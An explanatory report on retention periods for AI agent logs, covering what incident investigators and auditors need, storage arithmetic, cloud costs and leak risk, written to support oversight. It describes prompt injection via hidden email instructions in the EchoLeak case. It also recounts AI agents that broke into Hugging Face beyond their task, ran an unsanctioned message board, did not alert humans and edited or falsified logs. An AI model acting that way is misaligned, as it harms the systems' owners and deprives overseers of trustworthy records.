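# How long to keep the logs of AI agents: what oversight needs and what accumulated records cost

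## What agent logs are and how ordinary records add up to a burden

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. Unlike a chatbot's answer, an agent's output directly changes something, such as a file, a booking or somebody's inbox. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for and whose resources it uses. Principals hand work to agents largely so that they don't have to watch it, so much of the checking has to happen afterwards, from records. Software writes those records automatically, one entry at a time, and they stay on disk until somebody deletes them.

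### One run, entry by entry

Most agents work in the same simple loop, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes. The runtime (the program around the language model) starts a list of messages with its standing instructions and the user's request. It passes the list to the model, which returns the next step. If that step is a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the result to the list and passes the list back. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches its step limit. By then the list usually holds the user's messages, every tool call and result, and the model's intermediate reasoning and visible replies, though the user may see only a fraction of this.

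Keivan Navaie, a former adviser to the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A user asks an agent to schedule a follow-up with a Dr. Rossi in the week of 14 October. The agent reads recent email threads, looks for free times and checks travel time with a map service. It sends the doctor's last message to an outside summariser to extract dates, and uses a translation service outside the European Economic Area for a phrase in Italian. An attached discharge note mentions diabetes, so the agent labels the mailbox "endocrinology" for later sorting. A union organising meeting clashes with the appointment, so a scheduling plugin negotiates a new slot with the meeting's attendees.

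Laid out as a log, that run would look roughly like this:

| Step | Event record | Further content in the full log |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Time, user, session | The user's words, the standing instructions, stored facts about the user |
| The model plans | Model, amount of text processed, duration | The model's reasoning about what to do first |
| The agent reads mail | Mail tool, success | The threads, with the discharge note |
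| The agent checks the calendar | Calendar tool, success | That week's appointments, with the union meeting |
| The agent calls two outside services | Summariser and translator, success | The doctor's message, the Italian phrase, both replies |
| The agent labels the mailbox | Mail tool, success | The word "endocrinology" |
| The plugin moves the other meeting | Scheduling plugin, success | The attendees and their answers |

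The middle column consists of *event records*, short structured entries that give the time, agent, tool and outcome of an event without its content. A *full log* is the complete record of one run, with its instructions, model inputs and outputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The *reasoning trace*, also called the chain of thought, is the part of the full log that a model writes while working out what to do. A *summary* is a shorter text or table that a person or program makes from a full log to stand in for it.

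How much log data a principal holds depends on the agent's settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, Cowork, its agent for office work, exports only metadata by default, and includes prompts and tool details only if an administrator turns them on. The events include human approval decisions, API requests and errors, and a shared identifier links everything that followed from one prompt. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, similarly redacts prompts and tool arguments by default. From event records alone, Dr. Rossi's patient could learn that the agent called a translation service and that the call succeeded, but only the full log would show what the agent sent there.

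An agent's run also leaves data outside the log. Navaie's agent stores embeddings (numerical representations of the message and the invitation) to recognise similar tasks later, and these remain after the task ends. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured what agent frameworks leave on disk and found data scattered across working folders, session databases and hidden directories, often with several copies of the same content. Deleting the log may therefore leave much of its content stored elsewhere.

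### What the records are for

During a run, a monitor can use the records to catch and stop a tool call outside the agent's job, such as a scheduling agent issuing a refund. Most other uses come after the run. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, includes audit trails that help people investigate compromises and failures that spread from one agent to another, and check whether agents kept to their permissions. For investigations, the records need to show which retrieved document led to which decision and which decision led to which action.

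Records used as proof must also be protected from tampering, because an intruder who takes over an agent may erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends storage where records can be added but not changed, and chaining the records together so that tampering with one can be detected.

Complaints often come from people who never used the agent. Someone who attended the union meeting might want to know who moved it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that such a person may need only the one action that affected them, the authority behind it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get it corrected. A developer chasing a bug needs the detailed trajectory. No single version of the record suits both, and Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views that share one action identifier and one source record.

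Monitoring needs records only for as long as the run lasts. Other uses of logs begin only after someone has noticed a problem or asked a question. The *discovery delay* is the time between an agent's harmful or unauthorised act and the moment someone responsible learns of it. The *retention period* is the time between a record's creation and its scheduled deletion. If the retention period is shorter than the discovery delay, the records of the act will have been deleted before the investigation begins.

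*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is the most broadly backed recent statement of the need for agent logs. Its companion report on agents makes auditability one of ten principles, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Developers are responsible for logging inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. They also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers protect the logs against tampering and connect them to alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them must keep the audit trail coherent.

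Bengio and colleagues find that regulators in several jurisdictions are converging on a baseline of automatic, tamper-evident records from which an auditor can rebuild the chain of decisions. They also relay a warning from Google that logs become targets, since they may contain sensitive parameters and user inputs. The baseline sets no retention period, so an operator can follow it fully and still not know whether to delete a full log after a month or ten years.

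Keeping everything would be the wrong way to fill that gap, because a longer archive would not help the traveller who has a cancelled booking and nobody to complain to. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents on agent systems. They found that 37 clearly described traces or monitoring, while two clearly described a way to recover from a wrong action and one a way to contest it. A single coder did the main coding, the sample was chosen for its detail, and some controls may be undisclosed, so the counts are evidence about what builders publish, not what they run. Even so, they suggest that builders already describe traces well.

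### Wear and tear, and the slate that slips

Tenancy law calls the small losses that come from proper use "normal wear and tear." The Texas Legislature's *Property Code* defines it as deterioration that results from the intended use of a dwelling, and excludes anything due to negligence, carelessness, accident or abuse. In Ireland, the Residential Tenancies Board's *Wear and tear* guidance gives worn flooring and leaking taps as examples of wear, and burn marks and holes in doors as examples of damage. Tenants pay only for damage. The Board accepts more wear after longer tenancies and in homes with more occupants.

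An agent uses its principal's accounts, storage and good name, much as a tenant uses a landlord's property. Most log entries are like ordinary wear. For example, an agent whose job includes reading the calendar leaves a record when it does so, without anyone being careless. Damage is avoidable, as when an operator leaves a log open to the whole company or an agent copies a password into its own messages without need. *Soei* (2026), a study of five months of one developer's agent sessions, found strings resembling credentials in the raw records, many of them repeated by the agents themselves.

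English courts have had to decide whether a tenant is responsible for the damage that follows when ordinary wear is left unrepaired. According to *Fair Wear and Tear* (Chua, 1959), lawyers had generally understood since 1937 that an exception for wear and tear also excused the tenant from this further damage. The House of Lords rejected that reading in *Regis Property Co v Dudley*. Lord Denning gave the example of a roof slate that falls off through ordinary wear. The tenant isn't responsible for its falling, but ought to replace it before the rain comes through.

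The same distinction applies to records. An operator is not at fault when an agent's ordinary work produces a record of a patient's appointment, but it is responsible if it keeps that record for six years after anyone could need it. If the accumulated records then leak, it is no defence that each one was routine. The comparison has limits. An agent can't pay for repairs, so the duty falls on whoever runs it, who is often the principal as well. Unlike wear on a floor, a record can be removed completely, at least in principle, which makes neglect harder to excuse.

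### Why the limit has to sit on the total

Suppose a careful operator reviews each log entry and asks whether keeping it would do any harm. The answer is no for the calendar lookup, the map query and nearly every entry after that, so the operator keeps them all. Reviewing entries one at a time gives the same answer however many accumulate, because the concern is their combined effect.

Spending controls have the same problem, and the familiar remedy is to limit the total as well as each payment. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that make payments, checks each request against a per-transaction cap and then against limits on rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. If the cap is $50 per payment, an agent could make forty payments of $49 in a day and spend $1,960 without failing the first check. A daily limit of $500 would block the eleventh payment.

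The same problem came up much earlier in environmental regulation. A former US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Cumulative impact* (2010), covered effects that result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over time. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) records the repeal of that definition, but the phrase also describes a log store well.

Setting a budget for harm is harder than setting one for money, because somebody has to estimate how much each item contributes. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent may execute a tool call directly, includes an optional ledger that adds up the estimated harm of the agent's directly executed actions and blocks the next one if the total would pass a budget. This keeps the expected harm of those actions within the budget as long as no estimate is lower than the true expected harm of its action. Estimates that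 are only right on average don't meet that condition. Anyone who limits the total burden of stored records faces the same problem, and should err on the high side when estimating the burden a record could add.

The burden can also be greater than the sum of the individual records, because records can reveal more together than separately. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes agent actions that look reasonable in isolation but not in light of the session's history, as when one agent reads from a sensitive source and a later one writes related values somewhere else. Similarly, a mailbox label, a clinic's address and a clash with a union meeting reveal little in separate log entries, but together they describe one person's health and politics.

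### How large the stock gets

Yu and colleagues distinguish the cost of running a model (a flow), which ends with the task, from retained data (a stock), which persist and accumulate from run to run. This distinction matters most for a retention schedule.

The arithmetic is short. Let an agent or a fleet of agents produce a volume *v* of records each day, and let the operator delete every record when it is *T* days old. For the first *T* days nothing is old enough to delete, and the stock grows by *v* a day. After that, each day brings in *v* of new records and takes out the *v* that arrived *T* days earlier. The stock *S* settles at

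*S = v × T*

and stays there for as long as the daily volume does. With no deletion, the stock after *n* days is *v × n*, which has no upper limit. If use of the agent grows, the stock grows too, even under a strict schedule, since at any moment it equals the output of the last *T* days. Deletion is necessary for a stable stock, then, but not sufficient.

Yu and colleagues report that a supply-chain quoting system accumulated about 56 GB over roughly 1,000 recorded rounds of work, a figure that comes from its operator. At the same average, they calculate, a fleet running 10,000 rounds a day would add about 560 GB daily. Under the formula, keeping files for 30 days gives a steady total of about 17 TB, and keeping them for a year gives about 204 TB. Without deletion, the total would pass 600 TB within three years and keep growing. These figures cover everything the runs left on disk, including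 logs and other files, and a different framework might leave far less.

The formula also applies to each kind of record separately. If event records take up a hundredth of the space of full logs, an operator can keep them a hundred times as long for the same number of bytes. A *hold* is an order from a court or from inside the organisation that suspends scheduled deletion for certain records. The formula doesn't apply to those records, which accumulate until someone lifts the hold. *Zero data retention* is a contract term under which a model provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. It sets *T* to zero at the provider but doesn't affect the principal's own copies.

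The Irish board's guidance allows for more wear when there are more occupants or a longer stay. Similarly, *v × T* gives the amount of records that the agent's ordinary work should leave under the chosen schedule. If the store contains three times as much and no hold explains the excess, deletion has failed somewhere and the excess is more than ordinary wear.

The real burden of keeping records is their *carrying cost*, the monthly cost of holding a batch of them, including storage, handling and expected loss from exposure. Size in bytes is only a proxy for this cost. Storage can cost a single developer almost nothing, as it did in the *Soei* study, where the credentials in the raw records were the more serious liability.

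### The burden comes from the oversight

Records are the means by which anyone can check the agent, so the right amount to keep is not simply as little as possible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls the tension between this oversight and privacy intrinsic, which seems right. The discharge note makes Dr. Rossi's entry dangerous to hold, but an investigator would need it to see why the agent labelled the mailbox as it did. Redaction helps with passwords, which investigators rarely need to read, but it helps less where the sensitive content is itself the evidence.

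A retention rule that counts only the burden of records will always favour keeping nothing, because it ignores their value. It is like dropping *V* from *V − μP*, a formula used in research on preventing AI side effects. In that formula, a system maximises the value of its task, *V*, minus a penalty for its impact on the world, *P*, and the weight *μ* sets how much the penalty counts. *Low impact agency* (2023) explains that if the weight is too high the system does nothing, and if it is too low the system may do harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) adds that in some environments no weight avoids both problems.

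The GDPR's *storage limitation* rule prohibits keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Tying the limit to a purpose avoids the problem with a bare target such as "halve the log store by December", which the operator would probably meet by deleting the largest files first. Those are the full logs of the longest runs, in which the agent did the most without anyone watching. Giving the target to the agent would be worse, since an agent that was good at keeping its records small would leave the least evidence of its mistakes.

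## Decide which records each oversight task needs

Storage limitation ties every record to a purpose, so a retention schedule starts with the questions that somebody may later ask about a run. Finding out why an incident happened usually takes the most records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation. They sorted the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

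- *System factors* are in place before the run begins, such as the training data, the standing instructions and the code around the model.
- *Contextual factors* come with the particular task, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

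A table in the paper links each type of record to the causes it can help identify. Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps help with all three groups of causes, while most other records help with only one.

### What each record answers

The scheduling agent labelled its user's mailbox "endocrinology", and the user might complain because an assistant with access to the mailbox saw the label.

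The *system prompt* contains the standing instructions from the developer or operator. Without it, reviewers can't tell whether the agent followed those instructions. If an agent sorts mail by medical topic because the system prompt tells it to, the problem is in the prompt, which the operator can fix. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. Many runs share one system prompt, so an operator can store a dated copy of each version and put only the version number in each log.

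The *user prompt* shows what the principal asked for. "Sort my mail" would cover the label, but "schedule a follow-up" hardly would. Without the prompt, an investigator can't tell whether the agent exceeded the request or followed a vague one literally.

The *outside content* the agent read, such as emails and web pages, shows whether something misled it. This content is the main evidence of a *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. Saving only a link is risky because the page's owner may change or remove it.

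*Tool calls* show what the agent did, if the log includes their arguments, and *tool results* show what the tools returned. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders but gives generic advice when a rate limit blocks the lookup. If the log left out the error message, an investigator might blame the model.

The *reasoning trace* can show why the agent added the label. The agent may have added it so that it could find the messages again, or because a line in the doctor's email asked for it. Without the trace, investigators have to infer the reason from the action. Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action, so investigators should read the trace with some caution.

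Investigators need the *software and model version* to tell whether an update might have caused an incident. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model overly flattering, and OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. To re-run an incident, investigators also need settings such as the random seed.

*Timestamps and identifiers* put the entries in order and tie each one to a session, a user and a component. Without them, nobody could tell whether the agent read the discharge note before or after it created the label.

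These records may all omit a few relevant facts. For example, a log of screenshots from an agent's browser may not show whether the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues therefore also want developers to keep details of the tool's state before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

They also want the complete inputs to the model, since nobody can re-run a step without them. Saving every input in full wastes a lot of space, because each one repeats all the earlier messages. If a run has *n* steps and each adds *m* tokens (word fragments), the saved inputs total *m × n(n + 1)/2* tokens. For 100 steps of 1,000 tokens, that is about 5 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are distinct. An operator can instead save each message once, with its position and a note of anything the runtime cut or shortened, and rebuild the inputs when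 needed.

### What the public record of EchoLeak left open

In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs described EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

Ezell and colleagues addressed each group of causes using only public information. The code around the model did not catch the malicious input or the confidential output. The attacker had placed a request in an inbox that Copilot could read. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them and complied anyway.

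Those two explanations probably call for different repairs. Developers might mark untrusted text more clearly if the model couldn't recognise the commands as foreign, but this would do little if it recognised them and complied. To find out which happened, Ezell and colleagues write, investigators would need the activity log with the email, intermediate prompts and outputs, as well as the reasoning trace to see how the model weighed the instructions. They would also need documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences and the later patch to judge whether the patch dealt with the cause.

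### Checking a rule takes fewer records

Many audits never ask why an agent acted. The auditor only wants to know whether an action broke a rule and who was responsible. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that a defensible answer requires five properties:

| Property | Auditor's question | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log includes a database call but not the query or the data returned |
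| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log includes a sent email but not the blocked first attempt or the human approval of the second |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the action complied? | The rule requires approval, and no entry has a field for it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that made the call but not the agent that delegated the task |
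| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Somebody could change entries without leaving a sign |

Checking a rule under this scheme has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record has too little information to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable however many events the operator logs.

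Suppose an operator forbids its scheduling agent from sending health data outside the European Economic Area without the user's approval. An auditor can't tell from the event record of the translation call whether the agent broke the rule. The full text of the call would help, but so would two short fields in the record, one marking the text as health data and one recording the approval. The health-data field has to be correct when the software writes it, because nobody can check it once the text is deleted. A few such fields, if accurate, often let an operator answer compliance questions without keeping the full text.

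The two papers therefore lead to different lists of records. Nian and colleagues build their audit on tool calls, file operations, approvals and delegations, and don't require a record of every internal state of the model. Ezell and colleagues rely heavily on reasoning traces, but their table has no separate row for human approvals or handoffs between agents. An operator who expects both kinds of question needs the records on both lists. Neither paper sets an upper limit on what to record. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on audit design, not as one of the five properties.

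Speed is a weak reason to leave fields out of a log. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before execution and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### What reasoning traces added in the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with ExploitGym. Investigators worked from two very different sets of records.

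Hugging Face had records of the attacking agents' actions, which were enough to recover the commands and trace the route of the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running AI analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on a code sandbox that the attacking agents had used and matched them with logs from its own platform. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

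OpenAI also had the agents' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 full logs, which they call transcripts, and about 1.2 million entries from a software cache that the agents had turned into an unsanctioned message board. The entries contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The agreed scope was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

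The traces changed the account of why the agents attacked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents' actions alone would hardly have suggested this motive, because breaking into a data host and downloading private datasets looks like an attempt to get the test answers. News coverage such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave that as the goal. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for around 60% and task solutions or other agents' transcripts for roughly 30%. The exact split is uncertain because the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and say the two motives were often hard to separate.

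The traces also contained evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task. Many wrote that the attack was outside it and continued anyway. In an action log, this would look the same as confusion about the task's limits. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did, and some saw no way to do so. An action log would not show that they had considered it. If an operator learns that an agent looked for a way to report a problem and found none, the operator can add one.

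The agents posted their messages through tool calls, so a log of tool calls with their arguments would have included their requests, assignments and shared discoveries, even without reasoning traces. The traces were most useful for finding reasons that agents had left out of their messages.

Some of the missing data would have taken little storage to keep. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity. To measure the loss, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any operator with two independent records of the same events could run this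 check on its own logs.

Even a complete log is of limited use if people can't read it. Many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators spent about $400,000 in free API credits on AI agents to analyse them. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch.

Investigators can know which model version was used and still be unable to run it. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search training data. In August the investigators had the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but they couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. A principal that rents its model from a provider has even less control over whether an old version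 stays available.

### Some records must come from outside the agent's reach

An agent with a terminal can often change files in the environment where it runs, including logs stored there. OpenAI's agents commonly edited such logs. These edits didn't affect the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, because a separate mechanism had recorded them, but agents had still falsified small parts of some transcripts.

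Storing logs where the agent can't write is therefore necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that every entry was true when the software wrote it. For actions with serious consequences, the operator also needs a record from the system that received the action, such as the mail server, the bank or, in this case, Hugging Face's platform. The two records need a shared identifier, or somebody has to match them by hand. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face to have credentials revoked and learned that they had already been revoked.

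### A default period, with extensions

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and the other components. Incident reports can contain redacted versions, as long as investigators can request the full ones. Developers and deployers should keep full logs for a default initial period, and longer if an investigation needs them. Operators could also choose a longer period in advance where incidents are more likely or would be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions, can buy things through a user's account, or views weapons-related content.

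Ezell and colleagues recommend retention practices similar to Anthropic's at the time, but don't set a default number of days. Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected policy violation. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention. They suggest that strict eligibility rules for such contracts could reduce misuse, though screening customers would presumably do less to prevent accidents.

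Extending the retention period comes too late if the default period ends before anyone discovers the problem. Setting longer periods in advance for riskier agents is more dependable because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing the problem. But the riskiest agents often handle the most sensitive data, so the logs that are most dangerous to hold would be kept longest.

An operator can reduce this conflict by setting a separate retention period for each type of record. The ratings below are rough and assume an office agent with access to a mailbox. Outside content usually arrives as a tool result, so the table lists it separately from the short status and error messages that come with it. Bulk depends heavily on attached files. In the OpenAI case, file fragments made up about 87% of the entries on the message board.

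| Record type | Question it answers | Sensitivity | Bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | What had the operator told the agent to do? | Low for individuals, but may contain trade secrets | Small if stored once per version |
| User prompt | What did the principal ask for? | Medium to high | Small |
| Outside content read | Did something mislead the agent? | High, and often about third parties | Very large |
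| Reasoning trace | Why did the agent choose this action? | High, since it may repeat what the agent read | Large |
| Tool call with arguments | What did the agent do? | Medium to high, and may include passwords | Small, unless it carries files |
| Tool status and errors | Did the tool work? | Usually low | Small |
| Approvals and handoffs | Who allowed or delegated the action? | Low to medium | Very small |
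| Software and model version | Could an update be the cause? | Low | Very small |
| Timestamps and identifiers | In what order did things happen, and in which run? | Low to medium, since they can point to a person | Very small |

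## Estimate what accumulated records cost

An operator pays some costs once, when a record arrives, and others every month until someone deletes it. Loading a log into a search service and routinely reviewing each week's new sessions are one-time costs. The continuing costs, which make up the carrying cost, are storage, the risk of a leak and the work of answering requests about old records. Only the carrying cost changes much when the operator changes the retention period. The largest charge on a provider's bill may well be a one-time cost that a shorter period would not reduce.

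### What 45 coding sessions left behind

An estimate starts with the size and contents of a typical log. *Soei*, a preprint by two authors at Intel, measured both for a single developer. Its corpus is every transcript from VS Code Copilot's agent mode on the first author's workstation, covering 45 sessions between 23 April and 5 October 2026. The sessions were all real work, including chip-validation scripts, web portals, data pipelines and documentation. They contain 102,233 raw records and 20,577 tool executions, and take up 76.1 MB (the preprint also gives this as 72.6 MB, using binary megabytes). That is about 1.7 MB per session and less than a kilobyte per record.

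Six transcripts exceeded 2 MiB (about 2.1 MB) and held at least 48% of the bytes, so the other 39 averaged about 1 MB or less. The mean is still the right figure for budgeting total storage, but a few more long sessions would have raised it noticeably.

The researchers searched the records for strings that looked like credentials: GitHub, AWS and Slack tokens, private key headers, and password assignments. They found matches in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of those records were human prompts. The agent wrote the rest, about 97%, of which 654 were messages and 628 were arguments it passed to tools. Cleaning up only the prompts would therefore leave most of the matching records in place.

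There were far fewer secrets than records. The 208 highest-confidence matches came from five distinct tokens in 11 sessions. The other matches are less certain, since a pattern that finds password assignments can also match placeholder values. The paper reports a manual check of another part of the software, but not of the credential patterns.

They also built a *ledger*, a chained list of 42,398 events without the text of prompts, messages or commands. It took up 15.2 MB, a fifth of the raw size, and a search with the same patterns found no credentials in it. Reading and filtering the raw transcripts took 2.3 seconds on a laptop.

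The corpus covers one developer, one agent product and one technical field. The authors call it a pilot that shows the problem exists and roughly how large it can be, and they don't offer its rates as estimates for agents in general. Even if the 45 sessions were independent draws from this developer's work, the true share with credential-like strings could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 50%. Outsiders can't check the counts because the authors won't release transcripts that contain secrets. The search also covered only credentials. An agent that reads mail or answers customers might record fewer credentials but far more about people's health, money and families.

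### Storage and search at list prices

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 sessions a day, each producing 1.7 MB of logs, and deletes every log after 180 days. Multiplying the daily volume by the retention period gives 306 GB of stored logs. Google bills in binary gigabytes (GiB), and 306 GB is about 285 GiB.

*Object storage* holds files of any kind and is the usual place for bulk data. The hourly single-region rates in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* work out to about $0.02 per GiB per month in the standard class and $0.0012 in the archive class. An *indexed log service*, such as CloudWatch from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also makes the text searchable. The worked examples in AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch* use rates of $0.50 per GB received and $0.03 a month per compressed GB stored. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Costs* lists the same rates for the US East region. Searches cost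 another $0.005 per GB scanned, according to SigNoz's *CloudWatch Pricing Without the Confusion*, a guide from a software vendor.

| Item | Basis | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard object storage, Google Cloud | 285 GiB | $5.70 a month |
| Archive storage, Google Cloud | 285 GiB, with a one-year minimum charge | $0.69 a month |
| CloudWatch, loading new logs | 51 GB a month | About $25 a month |
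| CloudWatch, storing them | 306 GB compressed to a fifth, the ratio in AWS's example | About $1.80 a month |
| CloudWatch, finding and masking sensitive data | 51 GB a month at $0.12 per GB | About $6 a month |
| CloudWatch, searching everything | 306 GB scanned | About $1.50 per search |

The figures exclude free allowances, taxes and the cost of moving data out of the cloud. Prices vary by region, and keeping a second copy elsewhere would roughly double the storage charge, but no plausible adjustment would make any of these sums large for an organisation that runs 1,000 agent sessions a day.

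Loading is the largest charge in the log service. Cutting the retention period from 180 to 90 days would save about 90 cents a month, because the operator would still load 51 GB of new logs. Loading only event records would save much more. If those records were a fifth the size of the full logs, as the *Soei* ledger was, the loading charge would fall to about $5. The operator could then put the full logs in object storage, where an investigator can still get them but not search them as quickly. The operator could also use CloudWatch's infrequent-access class, which halves the loading price.

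Archive storage has minimum charges, which may discourage deletion. Google Cloud bills an archived file for at least 365 days, so deleting it after 180 days roughly doubles the effective price, from $0.34 to $0.69 a month in the example. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, the minimum for AWS's Deep Archive class is 180 days, which fits this schedule. Customers of either provider can delete a file earlier and pay for the remaining days, and a charge of a few cents shouldn't delay the deletion of a patient's discharge note.

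Google Cloud also charges $0.05 per GiB to retrieve archived data, so reading the whole archive once would cost about $14, as much as storing it for 20 months. That is a small price for an investigation, but it rules out the archive class for logs that someone searches every week.

Writing logs as many small files can cost more than storing the data. Google Cloud charges $0.005 per 1,000 writes to standard storage and $0.05 to archive storage. With one file per session, the operator would pay $1.50 a month in archive write fees, about twice the storage charge. Saving every record as its own file would take about 68 million writes a month and cost about $340 even in standard storage. AWS charges for an extra 40 KB of metadata on each object in two of its archive classes, more than 50 times the size of an average record in the *Soei* corpus. Bundling a day's sessions into a few large files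 avoids nearly all of these charges, but makes it harder to delete one person's data later.

Logs can also fill a local disk, which can stop the logging or the agent itself, so even an operator with no privacy concerns needs to delete some of them. At 56 MB per round, the average in the quoting system that Yu and colleagues described, an agent would fill 100 GB of free space on a laptop after about 1,800 rounds. The *Soei* developer's logs, at less than half a megabyte a day, would take centuries to fill the same space.

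Writing data also wears out the flash memory in solid-state drives, but storing it causes very little wear, so the wear depends on how much is logged each day and hardly at all on how long the logs are kept. A drive rated for 600 TB of writes would take more than 900 years to reach that limit at 1.7 GB a day. At 560 GB a day, the volume calculated earlier for a fleet running 10,000 rounds, it would take about three years, or less if the drive writes more internally than the software sends to it.

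### Reading costs far more than storing

Staff time quickly costs more than the provider's bill. If reviewers read 1% of the month's 30,000 sessions, spend ten minutes on each and cost $60 an hour, the review takes 50 hours and costs $3,000 a month. An operator should replace these assumptions with its own figures, but even a tenth of that sum would be many times the cost of storing the logs.

Ten minutes may also be too little. *Soei* mainly aimed to measure how often a coding agent finishes without checking its work, using rules that classify the actions after the agent's last edit. The first version of the rules flagged 42.1% of code-editing episodes as unchecked. The first author then read 30 flagged episodes and agreed with 20. Some errors came from the author's own assumptions. For example, the author had assumed that short import commands were not tests, but they were one of the main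 ways the agent checked its code. After three revisions the rate was 25.1%, and correcting for the remaining errors gave 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. A reviewer who trusted the first version would have reported almost twice the final rate.

A language model can read more sessions than people can, but this also costs much more than storage. At roughly four bytes per token, a 1.7 MB session is about 425,000 tokens. If a million tokens cost $1 to read, reading the session once costs about 43 cents. That is about 2,000 times the cost of keeping it in standard object storage for 180 days, which is about two hundredths of a cent. Even at one cent per million tokens, reading would cost about 20 times as much as storage.

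Difficult investigations cost far more. Wijk and colleagues used $400,000 in API credits after the Hugging Face attack, or about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, although some of the credits went on analysing the agents' message board.

Unread logs can still be useful. An operator can store them cheaply and pay for reading only when a question comes up. Event records can then be used to find the relevant sessions before anyone reads them. Routine review costs the same whether the operator deletes the logs after 30 days or 300. An investigation can cost more with a longer archive, but only if the investigators search the older part.

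### Expected loss from a leak

Unlike routine review, the loss from a leak depends heavily on how much the operator has kept. An intruder who copies a log store gets everything in it. If the store covers 180 days, that is six times as many sessions as a store covering 30 days, even though the agents did the same work each day. The simplest estimate of the yearly loss is

*E = p × N × L*

where *p* is the chance of a breach in a year, *N* is the number of records it would expose and *L* is the average loss per record. Doubling the retention period doubles *N*, and with it the expected loss.

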